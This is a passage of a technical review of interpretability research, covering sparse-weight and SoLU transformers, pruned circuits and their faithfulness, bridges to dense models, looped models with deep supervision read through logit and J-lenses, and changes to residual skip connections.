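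The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations should work in unfamiliar situations, since interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate unexpected behavior. It suggests testing them on gibberish, patterns a model must learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to defeat its safety training. A neuron could have one clear job in ordinary text and several in these cases, so a 90 percent figure applies only to the kinds of text used to measure it.

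Some critics object mainly to the broader conclusion. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's estimate could be right even if most neurons have a main job, because knowing what each neuron does doesn't explain how millions of them interact. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

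### Separating architecture from tools

The image results cover all four combinations of old and new architectures and tools, but with different measures.

| | Original InceptionV1 | Newer architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Older tools | Almost no last-layer neurons readable, but about 80 percent correct choices in the human study | ConvNeXt slightly below InceptionV1 in the human study |
| Newer tools | Many more neurons readable, deep layers still messy | 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons readable |

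Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* shows how to test one architectural change properly. The researchers replaced the activation function in transformer MLPs with one that multiplies each input by its softmax probability:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight. With two neurons, inputs of (4, 1) become about (3.8, 0.05), while (4, 4) becomes (2, 2). A neuron that is active alone keeps nearly its full value, but neurons that are active together reduce one another's outputs, which discourages the network from spreading a feature over several neurons. In randomized, blinded ratings, people found a larger share of neurons interpretable in SoLU models than in ordinary models.

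SoLU alone made the models perform worse, so the researchers added a LayerNorm after it, which restored most of the performance. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* quotes their suspicion that the LayerNorm let superposition back in through small activations, which it can enlarge. A change can thus make the strongest activations easier to read while moving some of the computation into weaker ones, which ratings based only on strong activations would miss.

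A similar experiment on InceptionV1 would add skip connections, batch normalization and each of the other improvements separately, then remove each one from the fully improved version. The networks would need to match in size and training data and have similar accuracy, and each would be trained several times. Raters would judge neurons from every layer with both the old and the new tools, without knowing which network each neuron came from. They would also judge random mixtures of neurons, to show how easily people find meaning where there is none. If architecture made the neurons legible, the improved networks should score higher with either set of tools. If the tools were mainly responsible, the original InceptionV1 should score almost as high as the improved networks when raters use the new tools.

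## Training with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all weights are exactly zero. This is a much stricter constraint than SoLU, and it leaves each neuron with only a few connections, which should make circuits small enough for a person to follow.

### Why weight decay doesn't remove connections

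Weight decay also restrains weights, but its pull on a weight is proportional to the weight's size, so it fades as the weight shrinks. Suppose the loss depends on a weight w as ½(w − a)², so that the best value is a. Adding a squared penalty ½λw² moves the best value to

w = a/(1 + λ)

This is zero only if a was already zero. A limit on the number of nonzero weights works differently, as an example with four weights shows.

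| Rule | Resulting weights | Connections left |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3, 1, 0.2, 0.1 | 4 |
| Squared penalty, λ = 1 | 1.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 | 4 |
| At most two nonzero weights | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |

The two rules also treat the axes of the residual stream differently. If a neuron reads only the first of two coordinates, its input weights are (1, 0). Rotating the stream by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71). The sum of squares is still 1, but the neuron now has two connections instead of one. A limit on connections therefore favors storing each concept in a single coordinate, or channel, of the stream, while little in an ordinary transformer does.

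*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows that it is risky to ignore the small weights in a dense model, meaning one with no limit on its number of nonzero weights. The study rewrote a one-layer dense model as direct connections between tokens, features and output words. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output made "utions" more likely, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, while useful connections came in all sizes. Deleting the 70 percent of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, but finding them required estimating every connection's effect over about 537 million tokens, a step that isn't needed for weights that are exactly zero.

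### Training a sparse model and pruning a circuit

Gao and colleagues trained all their models on Python code, and most have 8 layers and a stream of 2,048 channels. After each AdamW step, they keep the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a connection can return if its next update is large enough. The number of weights kept falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Ordinary weight decay is used throughout.

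Besides having sparse weights, these models are constrained to keep only the largest quarter of their activations wherever a block reads, computes or writes.

To measure legibility, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quote. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Each node in a circuit is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a stream channel at a point where a block reads or writes it. Each edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

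Each node i gets a trainable number τᵢ that determines whether it stays in the circuit:

xᵢ stays as it is if τᵢ > 0, and otherwise becomes its average over the training text

With the model's weights fixed, an optimizer adjusts these numbers to minimize

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how much each node costs. The switch from deleted to kept is abrupt and has no useful gradient, so the optimizer uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. The researchers usually accept a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. Their main measure of legibility is the number of edges left, averaged over the tasks as a geometric mean.

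### Two circuits

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the training data, strings often open with the token `("` or `('`. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to these tokens. One is positive for both, so it detects an opening quote. The other is positive for the double quote and negative for the single quote.

An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to select which token to attend to and the second neuron's signal as the content to copy. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type. A positive value raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises the score of a closing single quote. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in total, only 9 of which belong to this circuit, so they also take part in other computations.

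A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Extra tokens lower this average, so the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives among 10.

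Even before pruning, the model made the mistake predicted from its circuit on inputs outside the original task, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence of legibility than a small edge count. But the six channels in the circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

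### Legibility, capability and cost

At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model. Deleting a sparse circuit from the model severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Some of this advantage may come from how the researchers count nodes and edges. A dense model can spread a concept over many residual stream channels without performing worse, and each channel adds nodes and edges to the circuit. Arora and colleagues found that circuits in ordinary models can look far smaller when researchers count only neurons.

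Sparser weights also made the stream's activations sparser. Gao and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which rose as they removed more weights. The circuits provide evidence that some channels correspond to concepts. High kurtosis alone wouldn't show this, since Adam produces extreme but apparently meaningless channels in dense models. Forcing activations to be sparse helped up to a point, but beyond that it worsened the trade-off between capability and circuit size.

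In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both circuit size and predictions, because training can choose from more possible connections and each neuron needs fewer of them. Longer training lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

Models with sparser weights can score worse on other measures of legibility. When the researchers forced every node in a circuit to be either on or off, circuits from models with more nonzero weights generally lost less performance.

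Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the specialized circuits for such blocks do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect networks with scattered zeros ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

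Limiting how many neurons are active, instead of how many weights are nonzero, may hurt performance less. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could be active at once. It matched the loss of a dense model with an eighth as many neurons. An AI model that used descriptions of neurons to predict when they were active scored 87 percent on the sparse model's neurons and 61 percent on the dense model's, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For 14 of 15 further prompts, circuits of at most 50 neurons (median 12) reproduced nearly all of the predicted token's probability.

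### Bridges to dense models

Because sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one and placed a pair of maps, called a bridge, before each attention layer and each MLP. One map translates the dense model's state into the sparse model's state, and the other translates it back.

Training penalizes translation errors. It also penalizes hybrid models, which start in one network and cross a bridge to finish in the other, when their predictions differ from the dense model's. These penalties are meant to make the two networks do corresponding work at each layer, which matching only their final outputs wouldn't ensure.

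The researchers tested the bridges by editing a channel in the sparse model and translating the edit into a change in the dense model. In one test, they gave a 4-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quote, then set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the other test, they edited a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect was weaker.

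So a readable channel in the sparse model can point to a direction that matters in the dense one. These two edits don't show that the dense model computes the quote type with the same small circuit, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary.

### Can pruning invent a circuit?

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the difference in circuit size. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks and a weaker, less consistent advantage on the third.

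Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95 percent accuracy, although there was no reason for the model to have learned it. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Evidently, deleting the right parts of a model can produce a behavior that the full model doesn't have.

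Pruned circuits also generalized differently from the full model. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many pruned circuits seem to have done this, because they failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81 percent of those prompts right.

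Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average, as Gao and colleagues had done. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have been more faithful, though matching a pronoun would then take about 100 nodes. Drori attributes these failures to the pruning method, not to sparse training itself. The failures still make the 16-fold figure less certain, because it depends on pruning. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because its predictions held in the unpruned model.

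### Describing single weights

Researchers can also test sparse models without pruning them or choosing a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether a short description can specify when a single weight matters, across all the kinds of text a model was trained on.

They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model used those passages to generate 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that returns true or false for any position in a text. One function returned true at the words "import" and "from".

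To score a description, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the description was true. Recovery is the share of the damage this repaired. They also restored the weight only where the description was false, and called the share repaired the inverse. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the description is true lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A weight counted as interpretable if its best description scored at least 0.75 and was true at no more than half of all positions. The second condition excludes descriptions that score well by being true almost everywhere.

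The researchers then tested each chosen description on text that the language model hadn't seen. In the strictest test, the average score over ten samples of this text had to pass reliably.

| Model | Weights passing on one new sample | Weights passing the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

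These percentages cover only nonzero weights. According to the paper's summary, 12 to 31 percent of weights in sparse models have a short description, which matches neither column. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, consistent with the first column.

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training text. Removing a single weight from a dense model usually has very little effect, which makes the weight's role harder to identify. But the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size, so effect size can't fully explain the difference. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the percentages by up to 30 points but didn't change the order of the four models.

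A description of when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does. Most of the descriptions list tokens, and none tracks context such as whether a token is inside an open string. Even in the most legible model, most nonzero weights failed the test, though some may have roles that such short functions can't express.

### Will it work in larger models?

Closing a quote is a very simple behavior. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the forum post that announced the work, leogao's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), asked how the method would scale to the circuitry behind a model's goals and principles. That circuitry presumably takes far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The mathematician Elisenda Grigsby doubted that the method would extend to larger models with more varied and difficult tasks, in an MIT Technology Review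 article excerpted on the blog mishka-discord.

Gao and colleagues accept much of this. They don't expect to train a frontier model this way, and they say that complex behaviors may produce enormous circuits or have no simple description. They propose building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and looking for patterns that recur in larger dense models. They also suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviors, such as deception, and having AI systems interpret circuits too large for people. These are research plans that don't yet answer the objection. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

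Later work has reached larger models by making existing ones sparse after training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense matrix W with a product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

Each unit between A and B reads from a few channels and writes to a few others, so it can serve as a node in a circuit. The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2, leaving 26.77 million nonzero weights, then trained those weights on more text. The loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained from scratch with about as many nonzero weights.

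Converting GPT-2 took under 1 percent as many tokens as training the sparse model from scratch, not counting GPT-2's original training. The two models' circuits were broadly similar in size on two of four tasks. On the other two, deleting the circuits found in the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance, while the method still worked on the converted GPT-2. Only about 68 percent of the converted model's weights were zero, though, far fewer than in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. In Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, the researchers also found smaller circuits than competing methods did, but they replaced only one matrix.

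In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) left the weights dense and removed links between tokens instead. Ordinary attention gives every earlier token a nonzero share, and penalizing those shares would shrink them without making them zero, much as weight decay does with weights. They therefore gave each link a gate that is either open or closed, and trained the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its loss near a target.

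In OLMo-7B, only 0.44 percent of the attention links remained active, while the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. A model of this size can therefore use sparse attention with little reduction in capability. Across the models and tasks studied, circuits had up to 100 times fewer edges between attention heads and MLPs. But each component in these circuits is a whole attention head or MLP, and the dense weights inside it are as hard to follow as before.

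## Looped models and direct training of intermediate states

Training a network's intermediate states directly is a simpler way to make it legible than making its weights sparse, which takes a lot of compute. This method, called deep supervision, applies the unembedding partway through the network and scores the prediction there as well as at the end. Developers mostly use it to save computation, because a model that predicts well halfway through can stop early on easy words. It also suggests that intermediate states may be readable mainly because training rewarded readability, with skip connections and weight decay playing a smaller part.

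### Two looped models

A looped transformer applies the same layers several times in one forward pass, which adds depth without adding weights. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studies two such models whose training treats intermediate states differently.

Ouro, from ByteDance, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times, for 192 layer applications in total. The unembedding reads the state xₜ after each loop t, and training scores all four predictions:

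loss = Σ pₜ × next-token loss of Norm(xₜ) W_U, summed over loops t = 1 to 4

where pₜ is the weight given to loop t.

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats only a core of four layers. Two opening layers run once before the core and two closing layers run once after it, so 16 repeats give 68 layer applications. The core receives the opening layers' output again at every repeat. The training loss is computed only on the final output, but the number of repeats varies from one training step to the next, averaging 32.

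For comparison, Wang and Reid used Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 separate layers and no training of its intermediate states.

### Readable loop ends

At the ends of Ouro's first three loops, the logit lens agreed with the model's final top choice 60 to 92 percent of the time, and agreement was highest after loop 3. Agreement at the end of loop 4 is complete by definition, because that is the final state. One layer before the end of loop 4, agreement was only 71 percent, even though that state had passed through 47 more layers than the state at the end of loop 3.

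Wang and Reid also measured how much probability each readout gave to the token the model actually produced next.

| State | Readout | Probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, loop ends | Logit lens | 0.61 to 0.65 |
| Huginn, repeated core | Logit lens | 0.02 to 0.045 |
| Huginn, final state | Logit lens | 0.47 |
| Qwen, middle layer | Logit lens | 0.003 |
| Qwen, middle layer | J-lens | 0.019 |

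These are lower bounds because the researchers recorded only the eight most likely tokens at each position. J-lens vectors also accounted for more of the variance in Ouro's states (21.5 percent) than in Huginn's (10.2) or Qwen's (4.3).

The most informative comparison is within Ouro, where the logit lens's top-ranked token matched the model's next token at 64 to 71 percent of positions at the loop ends but only 1 to 7 percent in the middle of a loop. The same skip connections run through all these layers, so they can't explain why readability rises and falls so sharply.

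Huginn's core is weakly readable at every depth, where the top guess is correct at 15 to 25 percent of positions. Wang and Reid suggest that varying the number of repeats trains the core indirectly, because the output has to be good at many repeat counts. If so, a model can have somewhat readable states without explicit deep supervision.

### Why Italy doesn't cross the boundary

The J-lens can show what Ouro computes partway through a loop. For the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lens showed only words such as "boots" and "shoe" in the middle layers of loop 1. In loop 2 it showed "Italy", which appears nowhere in the prompt and remained readable in loops 3 and 4. For an easier question about the city with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" was the top word by the end of loop 1, while the answer to 47 + 38 did not settle in the middle layers until loop 4.

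"Italy" is readable in both loop 2 and loop 3. Wang and Reid tested whether the model simply carries it across by multiplying the loop 2 state by the average Jacobian from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.31 to 0.45 with the real loop 3 state, but "Italy" could no longer be recovered from it. A similar calculation within Qwen's stack preserved "Italy" even though the cosine similarity was only 0.19.

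Their explanation is that the end of each loop turns the model's conclusions into a prediction of the next word, and the next loop works out the intermediate concept again. A little more "Italy" in loop 2 might appear at the end of the loop as a little more "lira" on a question about money, or a little more "Rome" on a question about capitals. The effect is then clear on each prompt, but the effects point in different directions and mostly cancel in the average. The test therefore rules out a consistent average effect across the boundary, but not every linear relation between the two states.

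A second calculation fits this explanation. Let A be the Jacobian from a loop end to a later state and B the Jacobian from an earlier state to that loop end. For a single prompt, the combined effect is AB. For averages over prompts,

average of AB ≈ (average of A) × (average of B)

holds only if the variation in A and B from prompt to prompt is mostly unrelated. The two sides had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 1.00 at Ouro's loop ends, 0.69 to 0.95 partway through Qwen, and 0.25 to 0.84 between Huginn's repeats.

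In Huginn, an intermediate result stays readable for much longer. "Tokyo", the answer to a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, could be read from the second or third repeat through to the last few. Huginn evidently keeps recomputing the result from its input rather than storing it in the core. When Wang and Reid cut off the repeated input from the eighth repeat on, the median rank of such answers fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repeat, and then to about 40,000, which is chance level. When they replaced the input with another prompt's, even after 12 repeats, the answer always changed to the new prompt's answer.

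### Writing and removing concepts

Wang and Reid then changed the states to see whether the models use what the J-lens shows. In one test, they replaced one intermediate concept with another and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 42 percent of trials on Qwen. On Ouro, it did in 38 percent of trials when they replaced the concept in loops 2, 3 and 4 together, but in only 21, 29 and 25 percent when they replaced it in loop 2, 3 or 4 alone.

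Edits made only in loop 2 failed for a different reason than those made only in loop 4. In the failed loop 2 trials, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of the loop, then fell to 44 by loop 4 as the original answer returned to first place, evidently because later loops recomputed it. When the edit was made only in loop 4, the original answer was already in first place by the start of the loop, and the edit raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11.

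Removing concepts gave similar results. Deleting one concept from loop 2 changed none of Ouro's 42 correct answers, while deleting it from loops 2 to 4 left 30 correct. Deleting the ten J-lens directions that best reconstructed each state in loop 2 left 6 correct. Later loops can therefore restore a single missing concept, but usually not those ten directions at once. Deleting ten random directions from loops 2 to 4 left 37 correct.

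In Huginn, edits worked only in the last one or two repeats before the state the lens was fitted to predict. Replacing a concept there changed 13 percent of answers, and also editing earlier repeats made no difference. The figure is low partly because Huginn answered only 44 percent of these questions correctly without any edit.

In another test, the researchers inserted a concept the model wasn't using and asked the model to name it. The concept became Ouro's top answer in 31 percent of cases. Huginn failed for all 97 concepts, and Qwen failed too. Wang and Reid link Ouro's success to deep supervision, but Ouro was the only deeply supervised model in the comparison, so something else peculiar to it could be the cause.

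### Can people read the reasoning steps?

Supporters of looped models hope these models can reason in their internal states instead of in written steps. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for this in Huginn using problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the model should compute 6 before 7. On 67 problems that Huginn solved, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in rank during the early repeats, and the final answer usually ranked higher. On most problems the order reversed at about the sixth repeat, and Lu and colleagues do not explain why. They conclude that there is little evidence of readable step-by-step reasoning.

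The results depended on which lens they used. Besides the logit lens, they used a coda lens, which runs Huginn's two closing layers before the unembedding. On the output of the core's last layer, the logit lens returned words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens returned digits. On the output of the first core layer, the logit lens returned mostly digits, and the coda lens returned words such as "answer" and "clarification". During training, the closing layers are applied only to the output of the core's last layer, where the coda lens worked best. However, Wang and Reid found that the logit lens gave the next token its highest probability at that same layer, perhaps because they used chat prompts instead of arithmetic.

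Trained probes can find steps that a logit lens misses. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave small models a shuffled list of links forming a ring of 16 nodes and asked which node lay a given number of steps from a starting node. They applied the training loss only to the final layer's predictions. In a model that ran four layers eight times, linear probes decoded the nodes along the route in order, roughly one per loop on eight-step problems. The logit lens decoded every step in only one training run of each design they tested.

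The model also used these states. When Sesodia and colleagues replaced a state with one from a run that started at a different node, the model finished that run's route. They suspect that Lu and colleagues found so little partly because they trained no probes, though Huginn's training and the lack of a known correct step in ordinary text may also matter.

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, found a similar order in models that combine stored facts and were also trained only on the final answer. In chains of ten facts, they replaced the part of the state that their probes used to identify the current entity. When the replacement came from a different entity and was made after the first loop, the answer changed to match the new entity in 79 to 97 percent of cases. When it came from a different route to the same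 entity, the answer almost never changed.

The logit lens can sometimes read such steps without fitting. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained two looped designs on final answers only. In the first, the lens recovered the right intermediate result after each loop with 100 percent accuracy, even on inputs longer than any in training. This design uses as many loops as the input has tokens, so it is trained to have the final answer at the answer position after few loops on short problems and after many on long ones. An intermediate result in a long problem therefore appears where a short problem would have its final answer, which may be why the unembedding can decode it.

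That explanation is incomplete, because the second design had readable results at positions where it was never trained to give an answer. Liang and colleagues also found that both designs could give correct answers without representing every step.

A model's intermediate steps can become unreadable as problems get longer. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI, a method that trains a model to replace written reasoning with a few internal vectors. Each problem required repeatedly multiplying a number by a new input and adding 1, modulo 50. With two or three steps, the intermediate results were readable. With four or more, the researchers could read only the last one or two, with either the logit lens or trained probes.

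Liang and Pan attribute this to how much information about earlier steps each new step discards. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so the model can often ignore earlier steps. With a prime modulus, multiplying by any number except zero keeps all the possibilities distinct, so the model has to retain all the information from earlier steps. In that case, its accuracy fell and its intermediate results became hard or impossible to read.

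### When the instrument decides the result

A J-lens fitted to the final output, as is usual, returned only punctuation from Ouro's first three loops. Someone using only that lens would conclude that those loops contain nothing meaningful. Wang and Reid found "Italy" only after fitting a separate lens to the end of each loop. On Huginn, concepts seemed to accumulate over the repeats when measured with four unevenly placed lenses, but their level was nearly constant when lenses were added so that every repeat had one nearby.

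Training the readout can change the result substantially in ordinary models, too. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that at block 15 of Mistral 7B, the model's own output head agreed with the final prediction 5.5 percent of the time, while a copy trained briefly with the model's blocks unchanged agreed 30.2 percent of the time. But a trained readout can score well for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to detect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used probes to predict whether Ouro's answers would be correct. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.33 to 0.42, above the chance rate of 0.28, and the author couldn't find out why.

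Huginn's states look almost unreadable when judged by next-token probability, yet a J-lens aimed at a nearby repeat can find "Tokyo" in them. A claim that direct training makes states readable must therefore specify the readout. For Ouro, the claim applies to the unembedding, the readout used in its training.

### Changing only the supervision

Ouro, Huginn and Qwen also differ in size, training data and design, so comparing them can't show that deep supervision makes the state at the end of each loop readable. Weight sharing could be the cause instead, because Ouro's last layer has to produce a state the unembedding can decode at the end of loop 4, and the same layer also runs at the end of every earlier loop.

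Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, tested this with small looped models that shared their layers, data and training settings. Each model ran its layers four times, and they scored either only the last loop or all four. They measured perplexity by applying the logit lens after a given loop. The table gives the results for the 129-million-parameter models.

| Training | Perplexity after loop 1 | Perplexity after loop 4 |
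|---|---|---|
| Last loop only | 250 | 4.66 |
| Every loop | 4.98 | 4.97 |
| Every loop, with a penalty on state length | 4.67 | 4.53 |

Looped models with 44 million parameters had a first-loop perplexity of 1.1 billion when only the last loop was supervised and 5.58 when every loop was. The first loop became readable because of the supervision, since weight sharing was not enough to make it so.

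But in the models trained on every loop without the penalty, the later loops did almost nothing. Sharma and Vu trace this to normalization, which makes the loss insensitive to the state's length. These models had no normalization between loops, and their final states reached average lengths in the tens of thousands. A step of length 1 at right angles to a state of length 10 turns it by 5.7 degrees, but the same step turns a state of length 1,000 by only 0.06 degrees. Penalizing length kept the states short and made the later loops useful again.

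Massoli and colleagues ran a similar test with models that had memorized facts about invented people. They measured how much better a readout predicts a fact than uniform guessing does:

readable bits = log₂(number of possible answers) − loss in bits

For a birth city chosen from 200, a perfect readout scores 7.64 bits and a uniform guess scores zero. The researchers trained eight pairs of models. They scored one model in each pair on only its last loop and the other on every loop, and averaged the results over five kinds of fact.

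After the first loop, the models' own readouts scored 8.89 to 8.90 bits in models trained on every loop, close to the final value, and between −94.1 and −1.2 bits in models trained on the last loop only. Supervision wasn't the only difference, because the models trained on every loop also had a separate normalization layer for each loop. But a fitted lens, which can adapt to either kind of model, still scored at least 8.92 bits on the models trained on every loop and at most 5.3 on the others. Direct training therefore seems to have made the facts available earlier, as well as moving them into the unembedding's coordinates. The final scores of the two kinds of model differed by less than 0.011 bits.

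For a single state to predict well by itself, the loss apparently has to score each state separately. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained looped models to predict from a weighted mixture of the states from all loops, so training never scored any state by itself. Reading a single state instead of the mixture raised the loss by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, nearly as much as the gap between their smallest model (140 million parameters) and their largest (1.3 billion).

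Deep supervision also works without loops. *LayerSkip* (2024) describes training Llama 2 7B further with the output loss also applied to intermediate layers through the model's own unembedding. At layer 16 of 32, perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 1,900 to 8.12, while at the last layer it stayed at about 4.3. The method also skips layers at random, and the original model didn't get the extra training, so the added loss isn't the only difference between the two models. In models trained from scratch on as much text as their baselines, adding the loss, the random skipping or both improved results at the early layers but slightly lowered accuracy at the last layer on some tasks.

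Ordinary training may make the middle of a model harder to read. In unmodified Llama 3 models, perplexity at the earlier layers was 100 to 1,000 times higher than in Llama 2. *LayerSkip* attributes this to Llama 3's training on much more text. Both families have skip connections, so these evidently don't prevent the problem.

These comparisons show that training a state directly can make it readable by the readout used in training. Direct training isn't always necessary, since the logit lens worked on GPT-2 without it. It also makes the prediction readable, but not necessarily the reasoning behind it. When the answer is already available after the first loop, as in the models trained on every loop by Sharma and Vu and by Massoli and colleagues, the later loops may contain few further steps to read.

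Adding losses at intermediate layers can sometimes make a model's steps readable. Sesodia and colleagues trained a 32-layer model without loops on the ring problem. At a low learning rate it solved the problem, but on four-step problems the nodes along the route became readable almost only in the last few layers. When they used a higher learning rate and added losses at layers 8, 16 and 24, two of five models solved the problem, and the nodes became readable in order over a longer stretch of layers. No model learned the task at that rate without the added losses, so the comparison can't fully separate their effect on readability from their effect on learning.

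## Changes to the skip path

Almost all the models discussed so far carry their states forward by plain addition, which helps keep the coordinates the same from layer to layer. Developers are now replacing plain addition with other rules, mainly to make training more stable or models more accurate. The rules below change how much of the old state remains, but none of them rotates the features on the skip path. In some designs, it is also no longer obvious which vector to apply the unembedding to.

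### Normalizing after the addition

In GPT-2, normalization affects only the copy of the state that a block reads. With post-normalization, which the original transformer of 2017 used, the model normalizes the running sum itself:

xₖ = Norm(xₖ₋₁ + fₖ(xₖ₋₁))

Post-normalization rescales the sum after every block, which shrinks everything already in it. Suppose every block adds a vector as long as the starting state and at right angles to everything before it. After ten blocks of plain addition, the starting state is 30 percent as long as the sum (1/√11). With post-normalization, the starting state shrinks by a factor of √2 at every block, so after ten blocks it is 3 percent as long as the sum (1/32).

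Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, calculated how much each layer's output contributes to the input of every later layer. All earlier outputs have the same weight with plain addition, but with post-normalization the weights decay so quickly that only neighboring layers remain strongly connected.

Dividing a state by its length doesn't rotate it, so the unembedding's directions should still apply. But normalization layers usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Under post-normalization, these gains act on the running state at every block, so they could gradually distort its directions. The plain logit lens might therefore start working at a later layer in such a model. No published study appears to have checked this on two models that differ only in where they normalize.

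### Weakening or removing the skip connection

A skip connection carries forward the word the model has just read, but the model has to predict the next one. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to find where the model's states switch from the input word to the next word. In a passage about the Fourier transform, the early states of Gemma-2-2B mostly decoded to the input word, while states from layer 21 onward mostly decoded to the next word or something similar. In between, many readouts were fragments such as "lenker". Across 1,000 passages, the switch came at around layer 17 of 26.

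This is closer to the slow fade that nostalgebraist expected but did not find in GPT-2. Both models use skip connections, so their presence alone doesn't determine how long the input word stays readable.

Lys and colleagues then trained 12-layer models with 150 million parameters in which a number α weakens the skip connection:

xₖ = αxₖ₋₁ + fₖ(xₖ₋₁)

Because α multiplies every coordinate equally, it shrinks the old state without rotating it. Removing the skip connection entirely (α = 0) made training worse, so the experiments only weakened it. When the connection was weakened at one layer at a time, the first layer gave the clearest improvement in loss. When the layer was instead learned during training, the result was the last layer, and the model's scores on four text collections rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points.

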